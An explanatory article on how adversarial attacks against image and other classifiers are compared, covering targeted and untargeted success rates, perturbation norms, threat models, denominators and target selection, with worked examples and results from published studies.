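# Comparing adversarial attacks by success rate and stealthiness, in targeted and untargeted settings

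## Adversarial attacks and what it means to compare them

An adversarial attack alters the input to a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output, or a particular output that the attacker chose. Most research concerns classifiers, which assign an input (such as a photograph, an email or a software file) to one of a fixed list of classes. A typical image classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change to the image that gives a different class the highest score. Researchers call the changed input an *adversarial example*.

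Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the idea back to 1988, and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method, which is to follow the model's gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest) until the prediction flips. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose March 2025 edition is still the current one, is the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies these attacks as *evasion* because they change only the input, not the trained model. Tampering with the training data or the model itself is called *poisoning*.

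The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs or goals on which the attack reached its aim. Attacks are also compared by stealthiness, which is how hard it is for a stated observer, human or automatic, to notice the attack. New attacks appear frequently, but their reported improvements cannot all be real, because each attack outperforms its predecessors under a different experimental set-up, a problem that Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) criticise in *AttackBench*.

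### Any wrong answer, or one chosen answer

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, and an attacker alters the photograph to change the label. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than "stop sign", such as "speed limit" or "mailbox". In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses a label beforehand, such as "speed limit", and succeeds only if the classifier returns that label. If it returns "mailbox" instead, the targeted attack has failed, even though the classifier is wrong.

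In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define the goal of an untargeted attack as C(x′) ≠ y and that of a targeted attack as C(x′) = y\*, where C is the classifier, x′ the altered image, y the true class and y\* the target. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, but not the reverse. With 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet test, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one. With two classes the two goals are the same, though the direction of the error can still matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as benign.

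An attack's name can be misleading about whether it is targeted. In some runs in *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) aim at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn but count any misclassification as a success. These runs use a targeted search for an untargeted goal, and the meaning of the success rate depends on the goal.

### Norms, budgets and the threat model

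To say how large a change is, researchers mostly use a *norm*, which boils the change down to one number. Picture a grey image of four pixels with brightness values 100, 120, 140 and 160, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and two ways of altering it:

| Altered image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 120, 140, 160 (one pixel up by 40) | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 120, 140, 160, 180 (every pixel up by 20) | 4 | 40 | 20 |

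The L0 norm counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for the second image is √(20² + 20² + 20² + 20²) = 40. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two alterations are therefore equally large by L2, but the first is smaller by L0 and larger by L-infinity. None of the three norms measures how the changes are arranged. Raising two pixels by 20 and lowering the other two by 20 would give the same numbers as the second row, but it would speckle the image instead of brightening it. This is why there is a separate family of perceptual measures, which are meant to track what people see.

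A *perturbation budget*, usually written ε, is the largest change the attack may make, measured in one of these norms. Budgets in different norms do not convert into each other. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images, Scionis and colleagues use reference budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each of these two budgets allows changes that exceed the other. An image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attack that changes all of them by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget but has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attack that uses the whole L2 budget on a single number can change it by half its range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget allows.

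Attacks also require computation. The *query budget* is the number of times an attack may call the model it attacks. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, lists rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons an attacker would have to limit queries to a commercial service. In laboratory tests with full access to the model, the count usually includes both forward passes (running the model on an input) and backward passes (computing the gradient). Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 passes per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack.

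All of this belongs to the *threat model*, the stated goal, knowledge and resources of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture. The threat model also determines which attacks refute the claim. If the designers of a defence claim that it withstands changes up to an L2 size of 1.5, an attack that beats it with a change that is tiny in L-infinity but larger than 1.5 in L2 is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

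### What the attacker can see

A *white-box* attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters and any built-in defence, and can compute gradients directly. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In a *score-based* black-box attack, the attacker receives the model's confidence in the classes and can estimate the gradient from how those scores change between queries. In a *decision-based* black-box attack, the attacker receives only the predicted label, and a common approach is to start from an image that already gets the wrong label and reduce its distance to the original. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They use *gray-box* for anything between white-box and black-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

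A *transfer attack* needs no answers from the target. The attacker uses white-box access to another model, the surrogate, to build adversarial examples, and then tries them on the target. This can work because different models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes. Some attackers have no other option. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who wants malware to pass a victim's scanner but cannot query that scanner beforehand.

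The argument for white-box attacks is that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design, a principle Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, and that a model which withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less. But withstanding one white-box attack does not show that a model withstands attackers with less knowledge. Some defences obscure the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so a gradient attack fails where a black-box attack succeeds.

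### Two kinds of search

Attacks also differ in what they optimise. A *fixed-budget attack* takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change and J is a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the true class y. A *minimum-norm attack* turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that works:

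minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

(These are the untargeted versions. For a targeted attack, the constraint becomes C(x + δ) = y\*, and the loss rewards closeness to the target.) No one can solve either problem exactly at realistic scale, so every attack is an approximation and may miss an adversarial example that exists.

For each image, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails, while a minimum-norm attack yields a distance. Papers on fixed-budget attacks therefore report a success rate at some ε, and papers on minimum-norm attacks report a mean or median distance. Because "70% at 8/255" cannot be ranked against "median distance 0.4", researchers convert one kind of result into the other. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents a minimum-norm attack for the L0 norm, compares it with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every adversarial example that changes more than the permitted number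 of features. Cinà and colleagues instead rerun fixed-budget attacks at different values of ε to find the smallest one that works for each image. Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the four highest-ranked attacks were all fixed-budget attacks converted in this way, ahead of every attack designed to minimise distance, so an attack's intended objective is evidently a poor guide to how well it will perform.

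### Success, stealth and validity

A comparison has to establish that each attack succeeded, that it went unnoticed, and that the altered input is still *valid*, meaning that it keeps its original true label or meaning and could really occur. Image research mostly uses the perturbation budget as a proxy for both stealth and validity. Suya and colleagues describe the budget as a way to avoid raising suspicion, while Carlini and colleagues say that using it assumes small changes do not alter the true class. Both interpretations are reasonable for faint noise on a photograph.

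In other settings, validity and invisibility do not always go together. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. Anyone can see the stickers, but the attack is valid because the sign is still a stop sign. If an attacker deletes the word "not" from a film review, a reader may well overlook the edit, but the review now has a different meaning, so a changed prediction is correct. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, but the altered program must still do its damage. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which methods carried over from images produced examples that could not exist as real data.

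Real attackers do not seem to care much about norms either. The same taxonomy describes a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. This is a small sample from one product, but it is a reason to doubt that defenders should worry most about the attack with the smallest L2 distance.

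### Why the higher number may not be the better attack

Suppose one attack succeeds on 95% of images and another on 60%. The second may well be more impressive if it is targeted, has access only to predicted labels and has a perturbation budget of 4/255, while the first is untargeted, white-box and has a budget of 16/255. The gap in success rates reflects both the quality of the attacks and the difficulty of their tasks.

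Suya and colleagues found published papers that gave a new attack more knowledge than the older attacks it was compared with. When they let one of the older attacks use surrogate models too, the new paper's claim to be better no longer held. They also built the strongest attack so far for services that return scores for only the top few classes, but it still did worse than existing attacks that see only the top label. This result reflects how few people have worked on that setting. The extra scores can't hurt, because an attacker could ignore them and run the label-only attack.

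Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each from 0 to 100 by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of them had found. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the original code for APGD, a well-known attack, scored 90.9, while the version in a popular library scored about 26. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it had explored smaller changes. A mediocre attack could therefore have appeared better than APGD if it was compared only with the library's version.

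Comparing attacks matters beyond ranking them, because people also use attacks to measure defences. The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. Random testing is no substitute because it is likely to miss rare faults that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion. But a failed attack shows only that this search found nothing, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model classifies all 100 test images correctly, one attack fools it on 40 of them and another on 35, with 20 in common. The first attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, the second gives 65%, and the two together give 45%. The true figure could be lower still, but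 it can't be higher if the attacks' examples are valid and within budget.

Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that passed weak tests and then fell to stronger attacks, including 13 that a single team circumvented. They call results across papers "routinely incomparable" because the field lacks reliable benchmarks. The standard remedy has been AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, but Scionis and colleagues find that it leaves some room for improvement. They tested their own combination of attacks on 13 defences that they had not used to design it. Under L2, it came at least as close as AutoAttack to the smallest known changes on 12 of them, and under L-infinity a larger version did so on 10. The margins are mostly a few percentage points or less, and the comparison somewhat favours their combination because the "smallest known changes" come from the same pool of attacks.

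## Counting successes in untargeted and targeted attacks

Researchers calculate attack success rates differently, depending on which outputs they count as successes and which inputs they include in the total they divide by. In the formulas below, N is the number of test images, M is the number that the model classified correctly before the attack, and #(...) is the number of test images for which the statement in brackets is true. As before, C is the classifier, x the original image, x′ the altered one, y the true class and y\* the target class.

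In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) calculate the success rate over all test images for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Dong and colleagues do the same for targeted attacks, but for untargeted attacks they calculate it over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| | Untargeted success rate | Targeted success rate |
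|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | #(C(x′) ≠ y) / N | #(C(x′) = y\*) / N |
| Dong and colleagues | #(C(x) = y and C(x′) ≠ y) / M | #(C(x′) = y\*) / N |

Dividing the number of successes by the total number of inputs is simple and requires only the model's outputs after the attack. But it counts every mistake the model was already making as an untargeted success. An attack that returned each image unchanged would score 100% minus the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered inputs).

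How much the choice of denominator matters depends on the model's accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues ran some of their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where their three networks misclassified only 0.6% or 0.7% of clean images. An attack that did nothing would score less than 1% there, so the denominator hardly affects the results. ImageNet is harder, and the benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes an ordinary ImageNet model with a clean accuracy of 78.0% and a defended one with 49.0%. If success were counted over all inputs, the same attack would score 22% against the first and 51% against the second, making the defended model look more vulnerable than the ordinary one.

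If the success rate is calculated only over inputs the model gets right without an attack, an attack that changes nothing scores zero. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of models that combine sound, images and text, uses this denominator so that the models' ordinary errors do not inflate the rate. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) instead divides by all test signals in both the untargeted and targeted settings, as Qin and colleagues do.

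### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A flips 500 of these to a wrong label, and the other 200 images stay misclassified. One paper reports that A succeeds on 70% of all images. Another paper tests attack B on only the 800 correctly classified images and reports 65%. B flipped 20 more images than A (520 versus 500), but its reported success rate is five points lower.

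| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified images flipped | 500 | 520 |
| Success rate over all inputs | 70% | 72% |
| Success rate over correct inputs | 62.5% | 65% |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 28% |

B is better on every row, and the apparent lead for A came entirely from comparing a number in the second row with a number in the third. (Whether the two papers used the same images is a separate problem.)

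Converting between the rows is easy for anyone who knows the clean accuracy. As long as the images that the model had wrong stay wrong, two relations hold:

success rate over all inputs = 1 − robust accuracy

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate over correct inputs)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the second relation. For attack A, it yields 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.3. *RobustBlack* (2024) states that the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with 100% clean accuracy. This is consistent with both relations, because *RobustBlack* uses the rate over inputs the model classifies correctly, and the two denominators are the same when the model makes no mistakes. Carlini and colleagues ask for the clean accuracy in every evaluation because a defence that ruins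 ordinary accuracy may be useless. Readers also need it to convert one success rate into the other.

When two untargeted attacks are compared on the same model and images, the choice of denominator affects the gap between them but not their order. In this example, the gap is 2.5 points over correct inputs and 2 points over all inputs. The choice can change which of two models looks more robust, though. Suppose model X has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack flips 50% of the images it classified correctly, while model Y has a clean accuracy of 60% and the same attack flips 30%. Y looks more robust by success rate over correct inputs (30% against 50%), but X looks more robust by robust accuracy (47.5% against 42%). *RobustBlack* reports success rates because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary skill. That is a good reason when comparing attacks, but someone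 choosing a model to deploy would probably care more about robust accuracy, the share of all inputs the model still gets right under attack.

### Attacks that correct the model's mistakes

The assumption that wrong images stay wrong isn't quite safe. An attack may push a misclassified image into its true class by accident.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) included some attacks for which only the altered images were available, so it estimated their success rates using a similar set of clean images in place of the missing originals. It checked this method on 36 models and 19 attacks for which both the original and altered images were available. The estimates were too low because some images that the models misclassified before the attack were classified correctly after it, which offset part of the fall in accuracy. The ranking of the models was still consistent,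 so the estimates can be used for comparisons but not as success rates.

In the worked example, suppose attack A also corrects 30 of the model's 200 mistakes. The model then gets 330 of the 1,000 altered images right, so its accuracy falls 47 points, from 80% to 33%. That fall is 58.75% of the original accuracy, but the attack's true success rate on the images the model originally got right is still 62.5%.

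Robust accuracy can also be computed in two ways. Dong and colleagues compute the accuracy under attack over all altered images, which would give 33%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which would give 30%. The lower figure better represents the worst case, because an attacker who wants errors has no reason to alter an image that the model already gets wrong.

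### Leaving out the inputs on which the attack failed

Excluding images the model misclassifies before any attack is fair to all attacks because the exclusion depends only on the model. Attacks A and B are tested on the same 800 images. Exclusions that depend on the attack are much harder to defend.

*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports two success rates for its attack. In the best setting, the attack succeeded in 69.88% of all attempts on average. Excluding samples that the attack could not improve raised the rate to as much as 97%. The second rate is useful for diagnosis because it suggests that the attack nearly always works once it makes some progress. It is unsuitable for comparing attacks, however, because an attack that made no progress on 790 of 800 files and fooled the detector with the other 10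 would score 100%.

### Conditions besides the label

A wrong label may not be enough for an attack to count as a success. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, defines the success rate over correctly classified inputs, with three optional conditions: the label must be wrong, the attack must stay within a query budget, and the change must stay within a perturbation budget.

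The 20 attacks used five combinations of these conditions. Nine required a wrong label and a bounded change, six required only a wrong label, and two required all three conditions. Two others, GeoDA and qFool, fixed the number of queries and reported the median size of the change, which does not show what share of the images the model got wrong.

The survey's main example compares two untargeted attacks on the same ImageNet classifier. The Square attack had a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM had 100% (98% in the survey's results table). But Square's perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 5, while ZO-ADMM's had no limit. Without a limit, a success rate near 100% means very little, since the attacker could replace the image with a different one.

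When a minimum-norm attack changes an image too much, Dong and colleagues score it as if it had returned the original image. This always counts as a failure in their untargeted formula, but it occasionally counts as a success in their targeted formula because the original image may already have the target label.

### Images that already carry the target label

There is a reasonable case for dividing targeted successes by all inputs, including those the model already misclassifies. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, an attacker who wants the answer "ship" still has to change the input. But if the attacker wants "dog", the input counts as a success without any change.

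Suppose the earlier model, which misclassifies 200 of 1,000 images, has ten classes. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes and the target for each image is a random wrong class, the model already assigns the target label to about 200/9 ≈ 22 images. An attack that does nothing would therefore have a success rate of about 2.2%. With 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives 0.2 images, which is negligible. However, the result depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the target. If the target is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, all 200 misclassified images already have their target label, and an attack that does nothing would have a success rate of 20%.

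One correction is to measure how often the target output appears without an attack and subtract that rate. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of attack. The models it studies list the relations between objects in a picture, such as a person standing behind a car. The attacker poisons the training so that a small patch in the picture makes the model answer "in front of" for pairs whose second object is a car. The researchers measure how often this answer appears for such pairs when the patch is present, then subtract how often it appears wrongly in clean pictures.

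The correction makes a large difference for one of their models, RelationFormer:

| Version of the attack | With the patch | Without the patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial method | 29.7% | 29.5% | 0.2 points |
| Full method | 48.5% | 4.7% | 43.8 points |

With the partial method, the patch had almost no effect. The poisoned model predicted "in front of" for cars far too often, with or without the patch. This is why the partial method scores more than half as high as the full one in the first column.

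The subtraction is slightly imprecise. The rate without the patch leaves out pairs for which "in front of" is the correct answer, so the two rates cover slightly different sets of pairs. The difference can therefore be negative, as it was for an unpoisoned RelationFormer in one setting (−0.3 points).

Suppose an ordinary targeted attack ends with 300 of the 1,000 images on their target label, including the 22 that started there. Subtracting those 22 from the successes reduces the rate from 30% to 27.8%. Excluding them from both the successes and the total gives 278/978, or 28.4%. The cleanest option is to measure the rate on only the 800 images that the model classified correctly before the attack, because none of these could have started on its target label.

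Subtraction also works for untargeted attacks. Attack A, in its original form, scored 70% over all inputs, and leaving the inputs unchanged scores 20%. The difference of 50 points is the fall in accuracy from 80% to 30%. Dividing it by the clean accuracy of 80% gives 62.5%, the success rate over inputs the model originally classified correctly.

### Two counts from the same altered images

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted rate can't be higher than the untargeted rate for the same altered images and denominator.

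An attack's targeted success rate can exceed its untargeted rate when the two have different denominators. Suppose a targeted attack reaches its target on 480 of the 800 images that the model had right and on 190 of the 200 that it had wrong, and has no effect on the rest. By the formulas of Dong and colleagues, its targeted success rate is 670/1,000, or 67%, while the untargeted rate for the same altered images is 480/800, or 60%. The attack would appear to produce a chosen wrong label more often than it causes any error. The numbers are contrived, but they show why the targeted and untargeted columns of such a benchmark should be compared with care.

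Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, avoid the problem by using a single denominator for both counts. They built targeted attacks on one ImageNet model and tried them on another, using only images that both models had right. For each attack, they reported how often the second model made any error and how often it gave the target label. These are their results for attacks built on a model called DenseNet-121 and tried on one called VGG-19, with a random target for each image:

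| Attack | Any error | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum iterative method (an older attack) | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| FDA+ms | 91.9% | 21.7% |
| FDA+fd | 81.2% | 29.0% |

The two FDA attacks are variants of the researchers' own method, which alters an image until its internal representation in the first model resembles that of the target class. FDA+ms also pushes the representation away from the original class, while FDA+fd pushes it away from the original image's own representation. FDA+ms causes more errors, but FDA+fd more often gets the image classified as the target class. Both results held for all four pairs of models tested, with standard deviations below one point, so the reversal in ranking is not noise.

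The table also shows why both success rates are needed. The older attack, FDA+ms, gave about 70% of the images a wrong label that was not the target. Those images count as successes only in the untargeted setting, so the attack has a respectable untargeted success rate even though it is close to useless as a targeted attack.

### Which label the output has to differ from

So far, a wrong output has meant one that differs from the true label of the original image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three possible reference labels:

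- the model's original prediction, so that success means C(x′) ≠ C(x)
- the true label of the original input, so that success means C(x′) ≠ y
- the true label of the altered input, which may no longer be y

A toy example shows how these definitions differ. Each input is three switches, each on (1) or off (0). The true answer is "yes" if the first two switches are on. The model has learned a slightly wrong rule and answers "yes" only if all three are on. The last three columns of the table show whether the attack succeeds under each definition.

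| Change to the input | Model's answer | True answer | Original prediction | Original true label | New true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 to 110 | yes, then no | yes, then yes | success | success | success |
| 111 to 011 | yes, then no | yes, then no | success | success | failure |
| 110 to 010 | no, then no | yes, then no | failure | success | failure |
| 110 to 111 | no, then yes | yes, then yes | success | failure | failure |

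In the second row, the model correctly follows a real change in the input, but two of the three definitions penalise it for this. In the last row, the attack corrects the model's mistake, but the first definition still counts the attack as a success.

Diochnos and colleagues study rules of this kind, in which the answer is "yes" if certain switches are all on, and find that the definitions sometimes give significantly different results for how far an attacker can raise the error rate. They recommend the third definition because it is the only one that guarantees a real error. It makes sense in principle, and a perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples under it. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually have no labels for the altered inputs, so they can't measure error this way. That paper uses the true label of the original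 input instead.

The three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider both conditions close enough to true for accurate models and small changes. Suya and colleagues report that the black-box attacks they surveyed assume both. But Carlini and colleagues mention papers in which any departure from the model's original prediction counts as a success, even if that prediction was wrong.

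The choice of reference label can change a published success rate by a few points. Suppose that attack A, besides flipping its 500 images, changes the prediction for 150 of the 200 images that the model had wrong, and that 30 of these end up in their true class. Over all inputs, A changes the prediction for 650 images, a rate of 65%, while the output differs from the true label for 670 images, a rate of 67%. Over the 800 inputs that the model had right, both definitions give 62.5%. The first two reference labels are therefore equivalent when the rate is computed over correct inputs only. The third still requires checking whether the altered input means the same thing as the original.

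### Transfer rates

A transfer attack involves both a surrogate and a target model, so there are more ways to choose the denominator. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, counts only inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that also fool the target model. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) presents a similar rate as a new metric and reports it alongside the target model's accuracy on all the altered inputs.

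*TRS* (2021) instead uses a joint definition, in which an altered input transfers if both models were right before the attack and both are wrong after it (or, in a targeted attack, if both give the target label). An input that fails to fool the surrogate therefore counts as a failure, whereas the conditional rate excludes it. Inkawhich and colleagues also divide by the number of inputs that both models originally got right, but they count a success whenever the target model is fooled, even if the surrogate is not.

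Suppose both models are right on 700 inputs, and compare two attacks:

| | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that fool the surrogate | 350 | 700 |
| Inputs that fool both models | 280 | 420 |
| Inputs that fool the target model | 300 | 420 |
| Share of surrogate successes that transfer | 80% | 60% |
| Share of the 700 that fool both models | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the 700 that fool the target model | 43% | 60% |

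C has the higher conditional rate, but D fools the target model on 120 more inputs. The conditional rate has the same weakness as the malware study's 97%, because its denominator excludes the attack's own failures. An attack that fools the surrogate only on the easiest inputs may well have a high transfer rate.

Still, the conditional rate can be the right one for some attackers. Someone who needs to get any one malicious file past a scanner can try many files on the surrogate and send only one that works there, so C's 80% is the relevant figure. D is the better choice for someone who has to get a particular file through, because they can't switch to another file if the attack fails on the surrogate.

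## Choosing the target and reading targeted against untargeted results

The success rate of a targeted attack depends on which wrong labels the experimenter chooses as targets. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* that it is easier to make a model mistake a cat for a dog than for an airplane. Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same images.

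### Best, average and worst cases

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three cases, named from the attacker's point of view:

- **Average case:** pick the target at random from the wrong labels.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong label and report the easiest.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong label and report the hardest.

For a given image, let d(t) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model return label t. The best case is the minimum of d(t) over the wrong labels, and the worst case is the maximum. An untargeted attack needs only the smallest change that causes any error. With a perfect search, this is the same as the best case, because every error returns some wrong label. Suppose an image has three wrong labels, with d(t) equal to 0.3, 0.9 and 2.0, and the largest allowed change is 0.5. A targeted attack succeeds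 in the best case, fails in the worst case, and has a one-in-three chance with a random target.

Real searches are imperfect, so in practice the two are only approximately equal. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of attacking every label and keeping the closest result. Attacking every label on ImageNet would take 999 attacks per image, and they tried 100 random labels instead. Such a sample has about a 10% chance of including the easiest label. Their best-case distances for ImageNet are therefore probably somewhat too large, and their worst-case distances too small.

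These are some of their results on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, for 1,000 images that it classified correctly:

| Attack and measure | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their L2 attack, mean L2 size | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Their L0 attack, mean pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Fast gradient sign, success rate | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign, success rate | 100% | 99% | 98% |

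Their own attacks succeeded on every image in all three cases because they set no limit on the size of the change. Harder targets required larger changes. Measured by L2, the change was about seven times as large in the worst case as in the best, but only about twice as large on MNIST, which has just ten classes.

The bottom two rows are for fast gradient sign, which takes a single step along the gradient, and its iterative version, which takes many small ones. In the best case, both fooled the model on every image with the same average change, so an untargeted test would have rated them as equals. With a random target, however, the single-step attack almost always failed and the iterative one almost always succeeded.

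The average size of the change can also mislead when an attack sometimes fails, because it covers only the successes and so leaves out the difficult images. Carlini and Wagner tested several objective functions (the quantity that the search minimises) on MNIST. With one of the weaker functions, the success rate fell from 80% in the best case to 44% in the average case and 18% in the worst. The mean L2 size also fell, from 4.55 to 3.22 and 2.93, which wrongly suggests that harder targets need smaller changes. With their preferred function, which never failed, the mean rose from 1.94 to 3.47 and 6.03.

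### Picking a target from the model's ranking

Choosing the target before the attack, using the model's ranking of the classes for the unaltered image, takes less computation. The runner-up class serves as the best case and the last-ranked class as the worst. These choices are guesses about difficulty, and the last-ranked class may not be the hardest to reach. Carlini and Wagner instead determine the best and worst cases from the results of the attacks.

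Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, tested how much the choice mattered for their attack, BASES. It alters an image to fool a weighted mix of 20 surrogate models, sends the result to the model under attack, and adjusts the weights according to the scores that come back. The first query is thus an ordinary transfer attack. They attacked DenseNet-121 on 100 images:

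| Target | Mean confidence before the attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (runner-up) | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Assigned by the dataset | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Hardest (ranked last) | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

Even with the hardest targets, the attack fails on only three images, so most of the difference is in the number of queries. That difference is probably larger than it looks, because the mean seems to leave out the three failures. The method could run for up to 50 queries, yet the highest count for the hardest targets is 15. If each failure used 50 queries, including them would raise the mean to about 3.6.

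### Giving a targeted attack time to converge

Researchers used to regard targeted transfer as extremely difficult. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argues that they had mostly stopped their attacks too early. They usually ran 20 iterations or fewer, as in untargeted research, where success rates level off quickly.

Their test used 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition, each with an assigned target label, and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They compared three losses. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the target class. The logit loss is −z, where z is the raw score for the target class before the model converts scores into probabilities. Po+Trip, an earlier and more elaborate loss, also pushes the image away from its original class. All three attacks used momentum, small shifts of the image, and random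 resizing and padding to improve transfer.

These are the targeted success rates for attacks built on ResNet-50, after 20, 100 and 300 iterations:

| Model under attack | Loss | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
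| VGG-16 | Po+Trip | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3 | Po+Trip | 2.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 points after 20 iterations and by 29.9 points after 300. A paper that stopped at 20 iterations would have reported a near tie. Even 300 may be too few, since the logit attack gained nine points between 100 and 300.

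Zhao and colleagues explain the gap by a vanishing gradient. The slope of −log p with respect to the target's score is −(1 − p), where p is the surrogate's probability for the target, so at p = 0.99 the slope is a hundredth of its maximum size. The slope of the logit loss is always −1, so the logit attack keeps raising the target's score even after the surrogate predicts the target class. This leaves a margin when the image is transferred to another model. The explanation may be incomplete, because I-FGSM-style attacks like these use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and a small gradient does not by itself mean a small step.

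Stopping early can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In an easier test, which used several surrogates similar in design to the target model, Po+Trip had an average success rate of 56.8% after 20 iterations, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 iterations, cross-entropy was ahead, at 87.7% to 84.4%.

More iterations do not make up for a poor surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, no attack exceeded a 13.2% success rate on any model, even after 300 iterations.

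### Low-ranked targets

Zhao and colleagues then varied the rank of the target class:

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (runner-up) | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1000th (last) | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

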